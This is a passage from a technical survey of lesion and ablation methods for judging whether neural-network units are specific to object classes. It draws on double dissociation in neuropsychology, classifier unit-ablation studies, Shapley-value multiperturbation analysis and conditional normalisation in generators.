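David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examines a network that pronounces written words using their meaning. Some of its connections run forward from spelling towards meaning, and others loop back to refine the meaning. All of them are used to read both concrete and abstract words. Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, whereas removing 70% of the looping connections impaired concrete words more. Concrete words have more features of meaning in this model, so reading them benefits more from the refinement and depends less on the forward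 connections.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), thinks the disagreement here is mainly about the word "module". The two groups of connections do different jobs, and the two kinds of word rely on them to different degrees. Sets of units in a generator could be mislabelled as object-specific for the same reason. One set might control fine texture and another overall shape, with grass depending mostly on the first and trees on the second. Ablating each set would then dissociate grass from trees, although neither set is specific to either object. Adding columns for more classes would help to expose this, since ablating the texture set should also damage brickwork and gravel.

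A more radical version of the objection is that a double dissociation can appear without any difference in function. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to form English plurals and past tenses, then damaged copies of it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. Davies reports that 126 of the damaged networks kept at least 95% of their original performance on regular verbs but fell to 50% or less on irregular ones. One network showed the reverse. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Juola and Plunkett (2000), describes such cases as the tails of a bell curve. If the effects of lesions vary enough at random, anyone who examines many lesions will find two with opposite effects.

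Bullinaria's own simulations suggest that many of these results come from small networks, where one unit can contribute so much to an output that it acts like a separate module. As he added units and each contributed less, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which regular items withstood damage better than irregular ones. He could still produce a cross-over in a fully distributed network, but only by carefully balancing the items' regularity against how often they appeared in training, and by combining two types of damage.

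### The reply

Davies accepts that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself and argues that it never needed to. Like other scientific evidence, it can favour one explanation over another. Suppose that one theory gives two tasks separate systems and a rival theory gives them a shared one. By Bayes' theorem, a double dissociation changes the odds between the theories as follows:

new odds on separate systems = L × old odds on separate systems

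Here L is the probability of a double dissociation if the systems are separate, divided by its probability if the tasks share one system. Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's counts to estimate the second probability at about 1.3 in a million, which matches the chance that two of their lesions picked at random form a double dissociation. If a network with two separate routes produced such pairs more often, a double dissociation would favour separate routes. Davies proposes this experiment but gives no result.

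The figure of 1.3 in a million applies only to two lesions picked at random. A search of all 13,720 lesions would find 126 such pairs. A researcher who reports a double dissociation between sets of units should therefore say how many sets the search covered, and run the same search on the random sets. The balance between the two directions also matters because, as Plunkett and Bandelow point out, separate systems give no reason to expect one direction to be over a hundred times as common as the other. They also give a double dissociation more weight if the two lesions don't overlap, which is easy to arrange for sets of units.

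Much of the debate also concerns a bigger claim than specificity, namely that two functions depend on separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. This wouldn't show that people digest the two foods with separate systems, because nearly all of the machinery is shared and only some small component differs. This is a good objection to the idea that a generator has one system for trees and another for grass, but someone studying units is looking for the small components. If A affects trees and G affects grass, each may be specific among the tested classes even though the other 472 units in the layer serve both.

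Another of Chater's examples does threaten the claim about units. A person with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left. A person with injured legs can't pick fruit but can still write from a chair. This is a double dissociation, yet healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. A generator could have similar back-ups. Set A might normally help draw the grass, but if other units take over when A is off, its row would have a zero for grass under every control described here. To detect A's contribution, we would need to ablate A together with the units that could replace it, or average its effect over many combinations of ablations, as the Shapley value does.

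## What lesions of image classifiers show about specialised and shared units

Researchers have already collected for image classifiers much of the lesion data that is missing for generators. In a classifier, a lesion's effect on a class is the change in how often the network labels photographs of that class correctly. Several studies measured this for every class, in one case for all 1,000. They also led to a dispute over whether selective units matter at all, which stems largely from how the researchers measured the damage.

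### The ski resort units

In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed units from a VGG-16 classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It labels 53.3% of them correctly, compared with 0.27% for guessing. For each scene class, they switched off each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked the units by the accuracy lost on that class. They then set the top-ranked units to zero together, without retraining the network, and measured the effect on new photographs.

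For single classes they used a yes-or-no test, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. The four units that mattered most to ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just these four cut the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger lesions gave these results:

| Units switched off | Ski resort, yes or no (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
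| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important to ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Turning off the top 20 units for ski resorts leaves the network barely better than guessing at recognising them, but it keeps 88% of its advantage over guessing when only those 20 are on. Results for other classes are similar. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduces accuracy for that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 percentage points.

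Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether the 20 units are specific to ski resorts, because it averages over 365 classes. Removing the units lowers it by only 0.7 points, but getting every ski resort image wrong would lower it by at most 0.27 points. More than half of the drop must therefore come from other classes.

The last row of the table also suggests that classes share units. If the 20 units carried information only about whether a scene is a ski resort, the network could at best classify every ski resort correctly and give the same answer for every other scene. It would then be right on two classes out of 365, an accuracy of 0.55%. Its actual accuracy is 2.1%, so the 20 units must also carry information about several other scenes.

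Without a comparison with random sets of 20, these figures can't show whether the damage to other classes is unusual.

### Specific to snow, shared between scenes

Some units in this network must be shared between classes. Choosing 20 units for each of 365 classes makes 7,300 assignments across only 512 units, so each unit belongs to about 14 sets on average. Even with only the top four units per class, the average is nearly three classes per unit.

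Bau and colleagues also compared how many classes a unit matters to with how well it matches a human concept. Units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to match concepts better than units that were important to only one class or none. In this classifier, a unit that closely matches a concept is therefore less likely to serve a single class.

This makes sense if the concepts are objects and the classes are scenes. A unit active only on snow would help the network recognise every snowy scene, so it would be specific to one object but shared across many scenes. A lesion study that counts only scenes can't distinguish such a unit from one active on both snow and sand, and the second kind would cause trouble in a generator.

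### The dispute over selective units

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had asked whether units with a high class selectivity index are the ones a classifier depends on. They switched off one unit at a time in three networks, one for handwritten digits, one for small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and one for photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They measured how much this raised the loss, the error that training minimises, over all the test images.

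Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

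They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how networks work. They had tested selectivity only for classes, and noted that units selective for features, such as a texture or a part of an object, might behave differently.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. They removed single units from AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet18, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. Removing a unit that is active on beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. These two losses account for 0.1 points of the overall fall.

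Many other units followed the same pattern. Removing a unit that is active on waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The relationship with selectivity also reversed when Zhou and colleagues looked at the class most damaged by each unit's removal. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger loss in that class.

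Any "largest loss" is partly due to chance, because it is the worst of hundreds of noisy measurements. Each scene class had 200 test photographs. If removing a unit changed the answer on 10 photographs in each class, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the largest apparent loss among the 365 classes would typically be nearly 5 points. Chance could explain some of the small losses, but not those of 23 or 50 points.

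As a control, Zhou and colleagues also mixed the units of a layer into the same number of random combinations and removed one combination at a time. This damaged the worst-hit class less than removing real units did, so concentrated damage is not a general effect of removing part of a layer.

The reply shows that single units can be important to particular classes, but not that they are specific to them, and the paper's own phrase is a "subset of classes". Removing the bed unit damages at least two classes. Another unit, active on trade signs with a white background, matters to ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except lettering. It is also hard to predict which class will be damaged most when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this from measures of the unit's activity. It was right for about 39% of the units in networks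 it had not seen, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, in which some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

### Can removing a selective unit help?

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted single units from AlexNet and VGG-19 and measured the percentage change in the loss over 5,000 photographs. In AlexNet's layer fc6, which has 4,096 units, deleting some units improved the network, and these units were often selective.

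To find out why, the researchers took the 597 units that were more selective than the median and whose deletion lowered the total loss. Deleting one of these units raised the loss for the category it preferred and lowered the loss for the other categories combined. They concluded that selective units help the network classify their preferred category but hinder it in classifying others.

The first half of this result is informative, but the second half follows largely from how they chose the units. If a deletion lowers the total loss but raises the loss for one category, the loss for the others has to fall. The 597 units are only about 29% of the more selective half of the layer, so most selective units were not harmful overall. The effects are also tiny, with a median rise of 0.0002 for the preferred category on the paper's percentage scale. The test used the five photographs per category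 that the networks handled best.

When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once and varied the mix of selective and less selective units that remained, the network did best with both kinds.

### How one lesion can support both sides

These results are compatible. In a made-up classifier with 100 equally common classes, for example, unit V could be selective for bedrooms while unit W contributes a little to every class.

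| Invented example: change in accuracy after removal, in points | Unit V | Unit W |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | −20 | −0.3 |
| Each of the other 99 classes | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Average over all classes | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The two middle rows together show that the selective unit, V, helps only bedrooms, while the unselective unit, W, helps every class. This isn't visible from the last row alone, which makes V look useless or even slightly harmful and W look valuable, or from the worst-hit class alone, which makes V look by far the more important unit.

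We would expect a classifier to show small gains like those after removing V, because its classes compete for a single answer. Anything that raises the score for "bedroom" will sometimes make the network mislabel a hotel room as a bedroom. Without V, the network makes fewer of these mistakes and so labels more hotel rooms correctly. Zhou and colleagues saw similar slight gains for a few classes after many of their lesions, although the classes that gained had no obvious connection with the unit.

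### Layer, activity and the size of the lesion

The studies also differ in which layers were lesioned. The negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found came mainly from early layers, where units tend to represent textures and edges that help identify many classes. Kanda and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 in AlexNet's fc6 but only −0.09 in the next layer, fc7. A result from one layer is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same network.

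A unit's level of activity also matters. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer of four classifiers by how much more active they are for a chosen class than for others, and by how active they are on average. They divided each layer into 16 equal-sized groups, removed one group at a time, and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of all classes.

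Removing the group of units that were both highly selective and highly active usually did the most damage. In AlexNet, removing that group from the third convolutional layer lowered the rank of the correct answer by nearly 300 places for photographs of bookcases. For juncos, which are small birds, removing any one group from any layer lowered it by no more than 60 places. Removing selective but weakly active units did little harm, as expected, because their activity was already near zero. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak effects because they averaged over highly active and weakly active selective units.

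The pattern was less clear in the two newer networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, where other groups mattered too. The score also covers only the class that the units were chosen for, so it can show that a group is important to bookcases but not whether it is just as important to wardrobes.

Some units were much *less* active for one class than for others. A simple classifier trained on their activations could also identify that class accurately, but removing these units did not hurt the network's recognition of it.

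The number of units in a lesion also affects the result. A single unit can seem unimportant because others do the same job. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most damaging units for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and over 40 after ten. Removing random units had a negligible effect. A larger lesion can remove some of the redundant units together, but it is also more likely to include a unit that other classes depend on.

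### Raising and lowering selectivity during training

Removing a unit from a finished network shows what happens when a part it was trained with goes missing. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To test that, *Selectivity considered harmful* trained networks on the quantity

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

where the mean is taken over the class selectivity index of the units in each layer and then over the layers. Training makes the loss as small as possible, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The final layer, where each unit stands for a class by design, was exempt.

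Lowering selectivity did little harm. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell only below that. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the original level. Even the smallest increase in selectivity tested reduced accuracy, and at the strongest setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

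One possible explanation is that the networks kept their selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty doesn't measure. To check, the researchers searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. These combinations were also less selective in the penalised networks, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalty made little difference.

This is strong evidence that a classifier can work without much class selectivity in its units. It doesn't contradict the lesion studies, because a network can rely on a bed unit even if a differently trained network would have managed without one. Likewise, a generator that could in principle generate trees without any tree units may still depend on the ones it has.

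Standard training methods also change how concentrated the damage is. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's units at each training step. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the class it affected most, while removing a unit from the layer before did more. Whether units are specialised can therefore vary between layers and between training runs.

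### Lesions of face, body, scene and word units

The fullest set of off-target results comes from Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), neuroscientists interested in the brain's face and scene areas. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, they studied a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. They compared each unit's response to faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects, using the kind of test that locates such areas in people. This gave four non-overlapping sets of units, spread over many layers.

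They then trained a simple classifier on the network's output to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Before any lesion, its top five answers included the correct label 61.5% of the time, averaged over the categories. Finally, they switched off each of the four sets in turn and recorded the change for every category.

The rows were clearly different, with an average correlation between pairs of only 0.02. If two lesions hurt the same categories, their rows would be strongly correlated. The ten categories most damaged by the face lesion lost an average of 53.2 points, while the same ten gained 2.4 points under the scene lesion. The other sets showed similar contrasts. The researchers used separate photographs to pick the ten categories and to measure their losses.

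A control that lesioned the same number of random units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between categories. The experiment gives much stronger evidence than a single lesion would, because it includes double dissociations and effects on classes nobody had in mind when choosing the units.

The name "face units" is also misleading. ImageNet has no face category, and several of the categories impaired most by lesioning these units were dog breeds. Others, such as "seat belt" and "cradle", often have people in the picture. Lesioning the word units impaired recognition of insects as well as wallets and padlocks. So the sets of units differ from one another, and each is shared across several kinds of thing.

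Prince and colleagues found that the more strongly a category activated a set of units, the more accuracy on that category tended to fall without them, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. Activation is therefore a reasonable first guide to off-target effects in this network, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Someone about to ablate tree units in a generator could likewise first list the other objects for which those units are active and check these most carefully.

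A more recent experiment shows how a short list of classes can give a cleaner result. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) started from a model that handles images, sound and text. They trained it further so that units with similar responses would lie close together on a two-dimensional sheet, as in the brain. Then they suppressed the 10% of units in its vision part most selective for faces.

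Suppressing the face units reduced the model's ability to identify faces almost to zero but had little effect on its ability to identify bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories reduced face identification only modestly. Among these four categories, the face units look nearly specific to faces. But the four did not include dogs, the category that revealed the sharing in the 2024 study. The special training may also have made the units easier to separate than those of an ordinary network.

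### What carries over to a generator

The strongest lesson for generators is that results should be reported for each class, not only as an overall score, such as the FID, or as the loss in the worst-hit class. The 2024 study's row of 1,000 results, with its separate photographs and random control, is a good model for a table of objects in a generator.

The numbers from classifier lesions don't transfer to generators, because a classifier combines many clues. A lesion can stop it from recognising ski resorts by removing the clues of snow and mountains, even though the snow unit may be specific to snow. In a generator, the classes we count are the objects themselves, so if ablating a tree unit also removes grass, the sharing can't be explained by trees serving as a clue to some larger category.

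A generator may also have less need to share units between classes. If each of the classifier's 365 scene classes needs 20 units, a layer of 512 units is too small for every class to have its own set. But a generator that draws only churches may need to draw few common kinds of object, and 512 units are enough for 25 separate sets of 20. This is a reason not to assume that the generator's units are shared as widely as the classifier's, but it isn't evidence that they are specific to one object class.

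In a classifier, removing one class's units can also improve accuracy on another class simply by removing a rival answer. A generator can draw a tree, a wall and some grass in the same picture, so they compete for space but not for a single label. The pixel-based correction can often separate newly exposed walls from changes in walls that were already visible. A classifier's single answer has no positions, so a similar correction isn't possible there.

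As well as lesioning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues did the reverse and pushed units towards their typical response to faces. When they drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported a face for nearly every picture. These units strongly influence the answer, but "face" necessarily replaced every other answer, whatever the units did to the representation of scenes or objects. By contrast, when door units add a door to a generated church, the rest of the church remains visible, so the same picture can show both the intended effect and any side effects.

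Pixel counts can also reveal smaller effects than classification accuracy can. Accuracy changes only if a lesion changes the classifier's top answer or which answers make the top five, so a unit can contribute to a class even when the table lists a change of zero. If a lesion makes a generator draw slightly smaller trees, the pixel count changes. The loss used by Morcos and colleagues is also sensitive to small changes, but they summed it over all the classes.

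The best way to switch off a unit may differ between networks. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their mean did more damage than replacing them with zero. One would expect the opposite for units that are rarely near zero.

The lesion that leaves only 20 units on would be hard to repeat in a generator. A classifier still gives an answer with the other 492 units off, so the yes-or-no test can measure whether it recognises ski resorts. A generator with that many units off might produce an image so unlike a real scene that the segmentation model's labels would mean little. Adding units back in groups until recognisable scenery returns would be a more practical way to find out how much of the layer the generator needs to draw a tree.

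## Evidence from lesions of many combinations of units

Suppose that either of two units, J and K, is enough for a generator to draw a tree. Switching off only one of them changes nothing, because the other still produces the tree. A researcher who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither is involved in drawing trees, although switching off both removes the tree.

This kind of redundancy can also make a shared unit look specific. Suppose instead that only J draws trees, but J and K can each draw the grass. Switching off J then removes the trees and leaves the grass unchanged. A table of effects by class would show J affecting only trees, although J can also draw grass.

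In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built redundancy into a network of ten neurons (single nodes with one output each) to see which methods would detect it. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed the neurons whose functions overlapped. Correlating each neuron's activity with the network's performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no real influence.

Trained networks can compensate for lesions too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, the components that help a language model predict text that repeats an earlier passage. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition. The lowest figure came from GPT-2-large, where ablating a group of 184 heads removed all of the benefit, compared with 20% to 24% for random control groups. But this larger lesion also raised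 the model's error on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next word or word fragment typically fell by a factor of about 120. A lesion large enough to include the heads that compensate can therefore damage many other functions, as large lesions of classifiers can.

### Averaging over all orders

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a team's total result among its members. For a generator, we start with all the units off and switch them on one at a time. Each unit gets credit for what it adds at its turn, averaged over every possible order. If J and K can each draw the whole tree, there are two orders:

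| Invented example: amount of tree added | By J | By K |
|---|---|---|
| J first, then K | 1 | 0 |
| K first, then J | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

The single-lesion score for J compares the tree with both units on and the tree with only K on, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The score for K is also 0. The Shapley values give each unit half the credit.

For n units, the formula is

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

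where the sum runs over all n! orders, B is the set of units that come before unit i in an order, and v(B) is the output with only the units in B switched on. The values of all the units add up to the difference between the intact network and the network with every unit off. A unit that never changes the output gets 0, and two interchangeable units get the same value.

The case in which only J draws trees but either unit can draw grass now looks different:

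| Invented example | Trees | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| J, loss from a single lesion | 1 | 0 |
| J, Shapley value | 1 | ½ |
| K, loss from a single lesion | 0 | 0 |
| K, Shapley value | 0 | ½ |

Single lesions suggest that J is specific to trees and K is useless, but the Shapley values show that J is shared and that K is specific to grass, of these two classes.

### Multiperturbation Shapley analysis

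Going through every order is impossible for a real layer, since 512 units have 2⁵¹² possible on-off combinations. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multiperturbation Shapley analysis, which estimates the values from a sample of orders:

1. Choose the units to test and the output to record, such as the number of tree pixels.
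2. Put the units in a random order.
3. Switch them all off, then switch them on one by one in that order, recording the output after each step.
4. Credit each unit with the change in output at its own step.
5. Repeat with many random orders and average each unit's credits.

Lesioning the units of an intact network one after another gives the same information as restoring them in the reverse order. Each order is random and determines which combinations are tested, so most units are assessed while many others are off.

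Ghorbani and Zou (2020, *Neuron Shapley*) used Shapley values to look for class-specific filters (units) in Inception-v3, a classifier with 1,000 classes. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their contribution to one class. Removing the top ten filters for carousels cut accuracy on that class to 20%, measured on 25 photographs. For each of the four classes they present, removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy intact.

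These filters clearly matter to their classes, but overall accuracy is too insensitive to show that they are specific to them, as with the ski resort units. One of the two dumbbell filters that Ghorbani and Zou illustrate seems to respond to people with visible arms, who are not unique to dumbbell images. Shapley values solve the problem of redundancy, but testing specificity still requires computing them for the other classes.

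### A contribution for every pixel

The recorded output can also be the whole picture. In that case, each unit gets a separate Shapley value for every pixel:

φ_i(p) = average over orders of [x_p(B ∪ {i}) − x_p(B)]

Here x_p(B) is the value of pixel p in the picture generated with only the units in B on. A colour picture has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each unit therefore gets a contribution map with the same dimensions as the picture. All the maps come from the same set of lesions, so computing a map requires no more lesions than computing a single number.

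Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 50 with units J and K off, 120 with only J on, 90 with only K on, and 130 with both on. If J is turned on first, it adds 70 and K then adds 10. If K is turned on first, each adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, J contributes 55 and K contributes 25, which together account for the rise from 50 to 130.

Unlike the activation maps used in dissection, a contribution map shows a unit's effect, but it doesn't identify objects. If a unit changes the pixels of a lawn, we can't tell from the map whether the unit draws grass, makes existing grass greener or replaces gravel with grass. To measure contributions to a class, we have to run the segmentation model on each lesioned picture and use the class's pixel count as the output.

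### Lesions in a face generator

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the per-pixel version to a GAN that generates faces. They computed the resulting maps, which they call "Shapley Modes", for 1,987 filters using 32 generated faces, then clustered filters with similar pixel contributions.

Next, they removed whole clusters of filters. Removing one cluster affected hair colour, another the teeth, and a third the eyes. Each time, the remaining filters filled in the affected part of the face instead of leaving a hole.

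Clustering filters by contribution helps account for redundancy. Interchangeable filters have the same Shapley value at every pixel, so they should end up in the same cluster, and removing that cluster removes both a filter and its back-up. Choosing the 20 filters with the largest single-lesion effects could miss both.

The evidence for specificity is weaker. Hair colour, teeth and eyes are facial attributes, not object classes. Hair colour isn't a region of the picture, so pixel counts would miss a change in it. Teeth are usually visible only when the mouth is open, so a cluster that affects teeth might control smiling, which also changes the lips and cheeks.

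Dixit and colleagues present their lesion results as example images. These show that the clusters can alter the named attributes, but not how often the rest of the face stays the same. A face segmentation model could measure the changes in skin, lips, eyebrows and background over thousands of new faces. A larger sample would also help with the clustering, because an attribute present in one face in eight would appear in only about four of the 32 faces.

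### Measuring how widely a function is spread

Dixit and colleagues also use an index based on entropy to measure how widely a function is spread over units. Entropy is low when one member has nearly all of a total and high when the members have equal shares. For N units, an index of this kind, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

D = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln N

where p_i is the size of unit i's contribution, ignoring its sign, divided by the sum of the sizes for all units. If one unit does everything, D is 0. If all units contribute equally, D is 1. Four units with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have a D of 0.68.

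Dixit and colleagues applied their index to networks that classify handwritten digits, not to the face GAN. The index also doesn't measure whether a unit is specific to one class. If one unit draws all the trees and all the grass, D is 0 for both classes, even though they share the unit. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues arranged contributions in a matrix of neurons and tasks, then separately measured the "localization" of each task from its column and the "specialization" of each neuron from its row.

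Applying the same entropy formula to a row gives a score for one unit's specificity. This is an extension made here, not a result from the face-GAN study. Let φ_ic be the Shapley value of unit i for class c, expressed as a share of that class's normal pixel count so that large classes don't dominate. Then

q_c = |φ_ic| / Σ |φ_ic| and H_i = −Σ q_c ln q_c

with both sums running over the classes. For C classes, H_i / ln C is 0 if the unit contributes to only one class and 1 if it contributes equally to all of them.

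In the invented example, J has Shapley values of 1 for trees and ½ for grass, so its shares are two thirds and one third, and H is 0.64. Adding buildings and sky, which J doesn't affect, makes four classes and gives a scaled score of 0.64 / ln 4 = 0.46. K scores 0 because it contributes only to grass. If the scores used single-lesion losses instead of Shapley values, J would score 0 and K would have no score.

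The scaled score has the same defect as the class selectivity index. If we add 96 more classes that J doesn't affect, J's score falls from 0.46 to 0.14, although J contributes as much to grass as before. A better measure is e^H, which omits the division by ln C and can be read as an effective number of classes. It is 1.9 for J however many unaffected classes we include, and 1 for a unit specific to one class.

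Random error, by contrast, raises e^H. Suppose a unit contributes 2% of the trees and nothing to the other 334 classes, but sampling error gives each of those classes an apparent contribution of 0.05% on average. These errors add up to 16.7%, so the trees' share is only 11% and a specific unit looks widely shared. Classes that compete for pixels cause a similar problem, since a unit that draws trees has a negative contribution to the buildings they cover. To avoid this, the researcher can leave out pixels labelled as trees in either of the two pictures being compared, although the contributions then no longer add up exactly to the total.

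### Cost and sampling error

Lesioning 512 units one after another in a thousand different orders requires 512,000 lesions. With 100 pictures per lesion, that is about 51 million pictures, compared with about 51,000 for lesioning each unit once. If a computer can generate and segment 100 pictures per second, the full analysis takes about six days and the single lesions take less than nine minutes.

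Ghorbani and Zou needed 21 hours on 100 machines to estimate the contributions of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, even with two shortcuts. They stopped removing filters in a given order once the network had lost nearly all of its accuracy, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples to 8.7% of the original. This shortcut suits a search for the most important filters, but a claim of specificity depends on the small contributions to other classes, which the shortcut isn't designed to measure precisely.

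The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Suppose a unit's contribution to grass varies between orders with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. After 1,000 orders, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.12 points, which is wide compared with the 0.2% each unit would account for if all 512 contributed equally to the grass.

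Guaranteed bounds are wider still. The one that Ghorbani and Zou use is

error ≤ √(2V ln(2/δ) / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where V is the variance of the sampled contributions, R is their possible range, t is the number of samples and δ is the allowed chance of being wrong. With R = 1, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, the second term alone is 0.7 percentage points. Ghorbani and Zou found this bound pessimistic in practice, so repeating the analysis with new random orders may give a more realistic idea of the error.

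Gradients can be used to estimate how the output would respond to small changes in every component, without lesioning each one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses them to score the components of a diffusion model on pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door". The scores approximate the effect of changing one component at a time, so they are no substitute for testing whether two components compensate for each other's loss. The paper checks the scores by swapping high-scoring components between generations and judging whether the attribute changes. Gradients do not always save much time. In the comparison on Inception-v3, a gradient method took 19 hours, and removing the ten filters it ranked highest for the carousel class left accuracy on that class at 64%.

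### What the average says about the intact network

*Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) interprets a unit's value as the expected rise in error from removing it after a random subset of the other units has already been removed. The unit is equally likely to be at any position in a random removal order, so in a layer of 512 units, about 256 of the others are already off on average.

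Networks often stop working long before that point. Inception-v3 failed after losing about 10% of its filters at random, and a smaller classifier, SqueezeNet, after losing about 20%. If a generator is similarly fragile, most of the pictures it makes with units lesioned will contain no recognisable trees or grass, and the segmentation model will make more mistakes on them. The average would then mix a few informative comparisons with many that are weak evidence of how the generator normally draws.

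The average also hides how units work together. With two units, very different arrangements can give the same Shapley value:

| Invented example: amount of tree | Either unit is enough | Both are needed | Each draws half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one unit on | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both units on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss when J alone is switched off | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value of J | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction between J and K | −1 | 1 | 0 |

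The last row uses a measure from *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022). The measure is the contribution of the pair, treated as a single unit, minus the contribution of each member when the other is off. A negative value indicates redundancy, and a positive value means the units contribute more together than separately.

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned a network of 19 neurons that plays *Space Invaders*. Removing neuron 0 alone had almost no effect on the score, even though it had the highest Shapley value. Neuron 0 represents the action of doing nothing. One connection drives it, and a connection from the neuron to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection made the player freeze, but cutting both connections restored its play.

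They conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking. Still, the single lesion correctly shows that the network can play without neuron 0 when the rest of the network is intact. The neuron's high Shapley value reflects what its connections do across many damaged versions of the network. Both results are needed to understand the neuron, but only the single lesion shows the effect of removing it alone.

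The same applies to a tree unit with a Shapley value above zero for grass but no effect on grass when ablated alone. The unit can influence grass when other units are missing, so it isn't strictly specific to trees. But a user could switch it off to remove trees without losing any grass. Switching off 20 tree units together could still affect grass, because the set may include units that compensate for one another.

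A unit that adds grass in some combinations and removes it in others may still have a Shapley value of zero, because its contributions average out. Researchers should therefore also report how much the contributions vary.

For a claim about the intact generator, it makes sense to measure each unit's effect after switching off small random sets of other units, such as 1%, 2% and 5% of the layer. The results would no longer be Shapley values and could miss a unit with many back-ups. But the pictures would probably still contain recognisable objects, and comparing the three levels would show how quickly an effect on grass appears as more back-ups are switched off.

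## Evidence from comparing one unit across conditions

In a generator that takes a class label, a researcher can change the context in which a unit operates by changing the label. Lesioning other units also changes that context, but it damages the network. A unit that helps draw trees under one label and people under another is shared, even if it looks specific under each label alone.

### How a label reaches a unit

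A class-conditional generator receives a label, such as "castle" or "speedboat", along with its random numbers, so one network can draw many classes. Many of these generators use conditional normalisation. For a unit u and a label c, it computes

y_u = γ_u(c) × (x_u − μ_u) / σ_u + β_u(c)

Here x_u is the unit's value at one position, and μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of its values. The scale γ and shift β are learned numbers that differ between labels. A ReLU step then usually sets negative results to zero.

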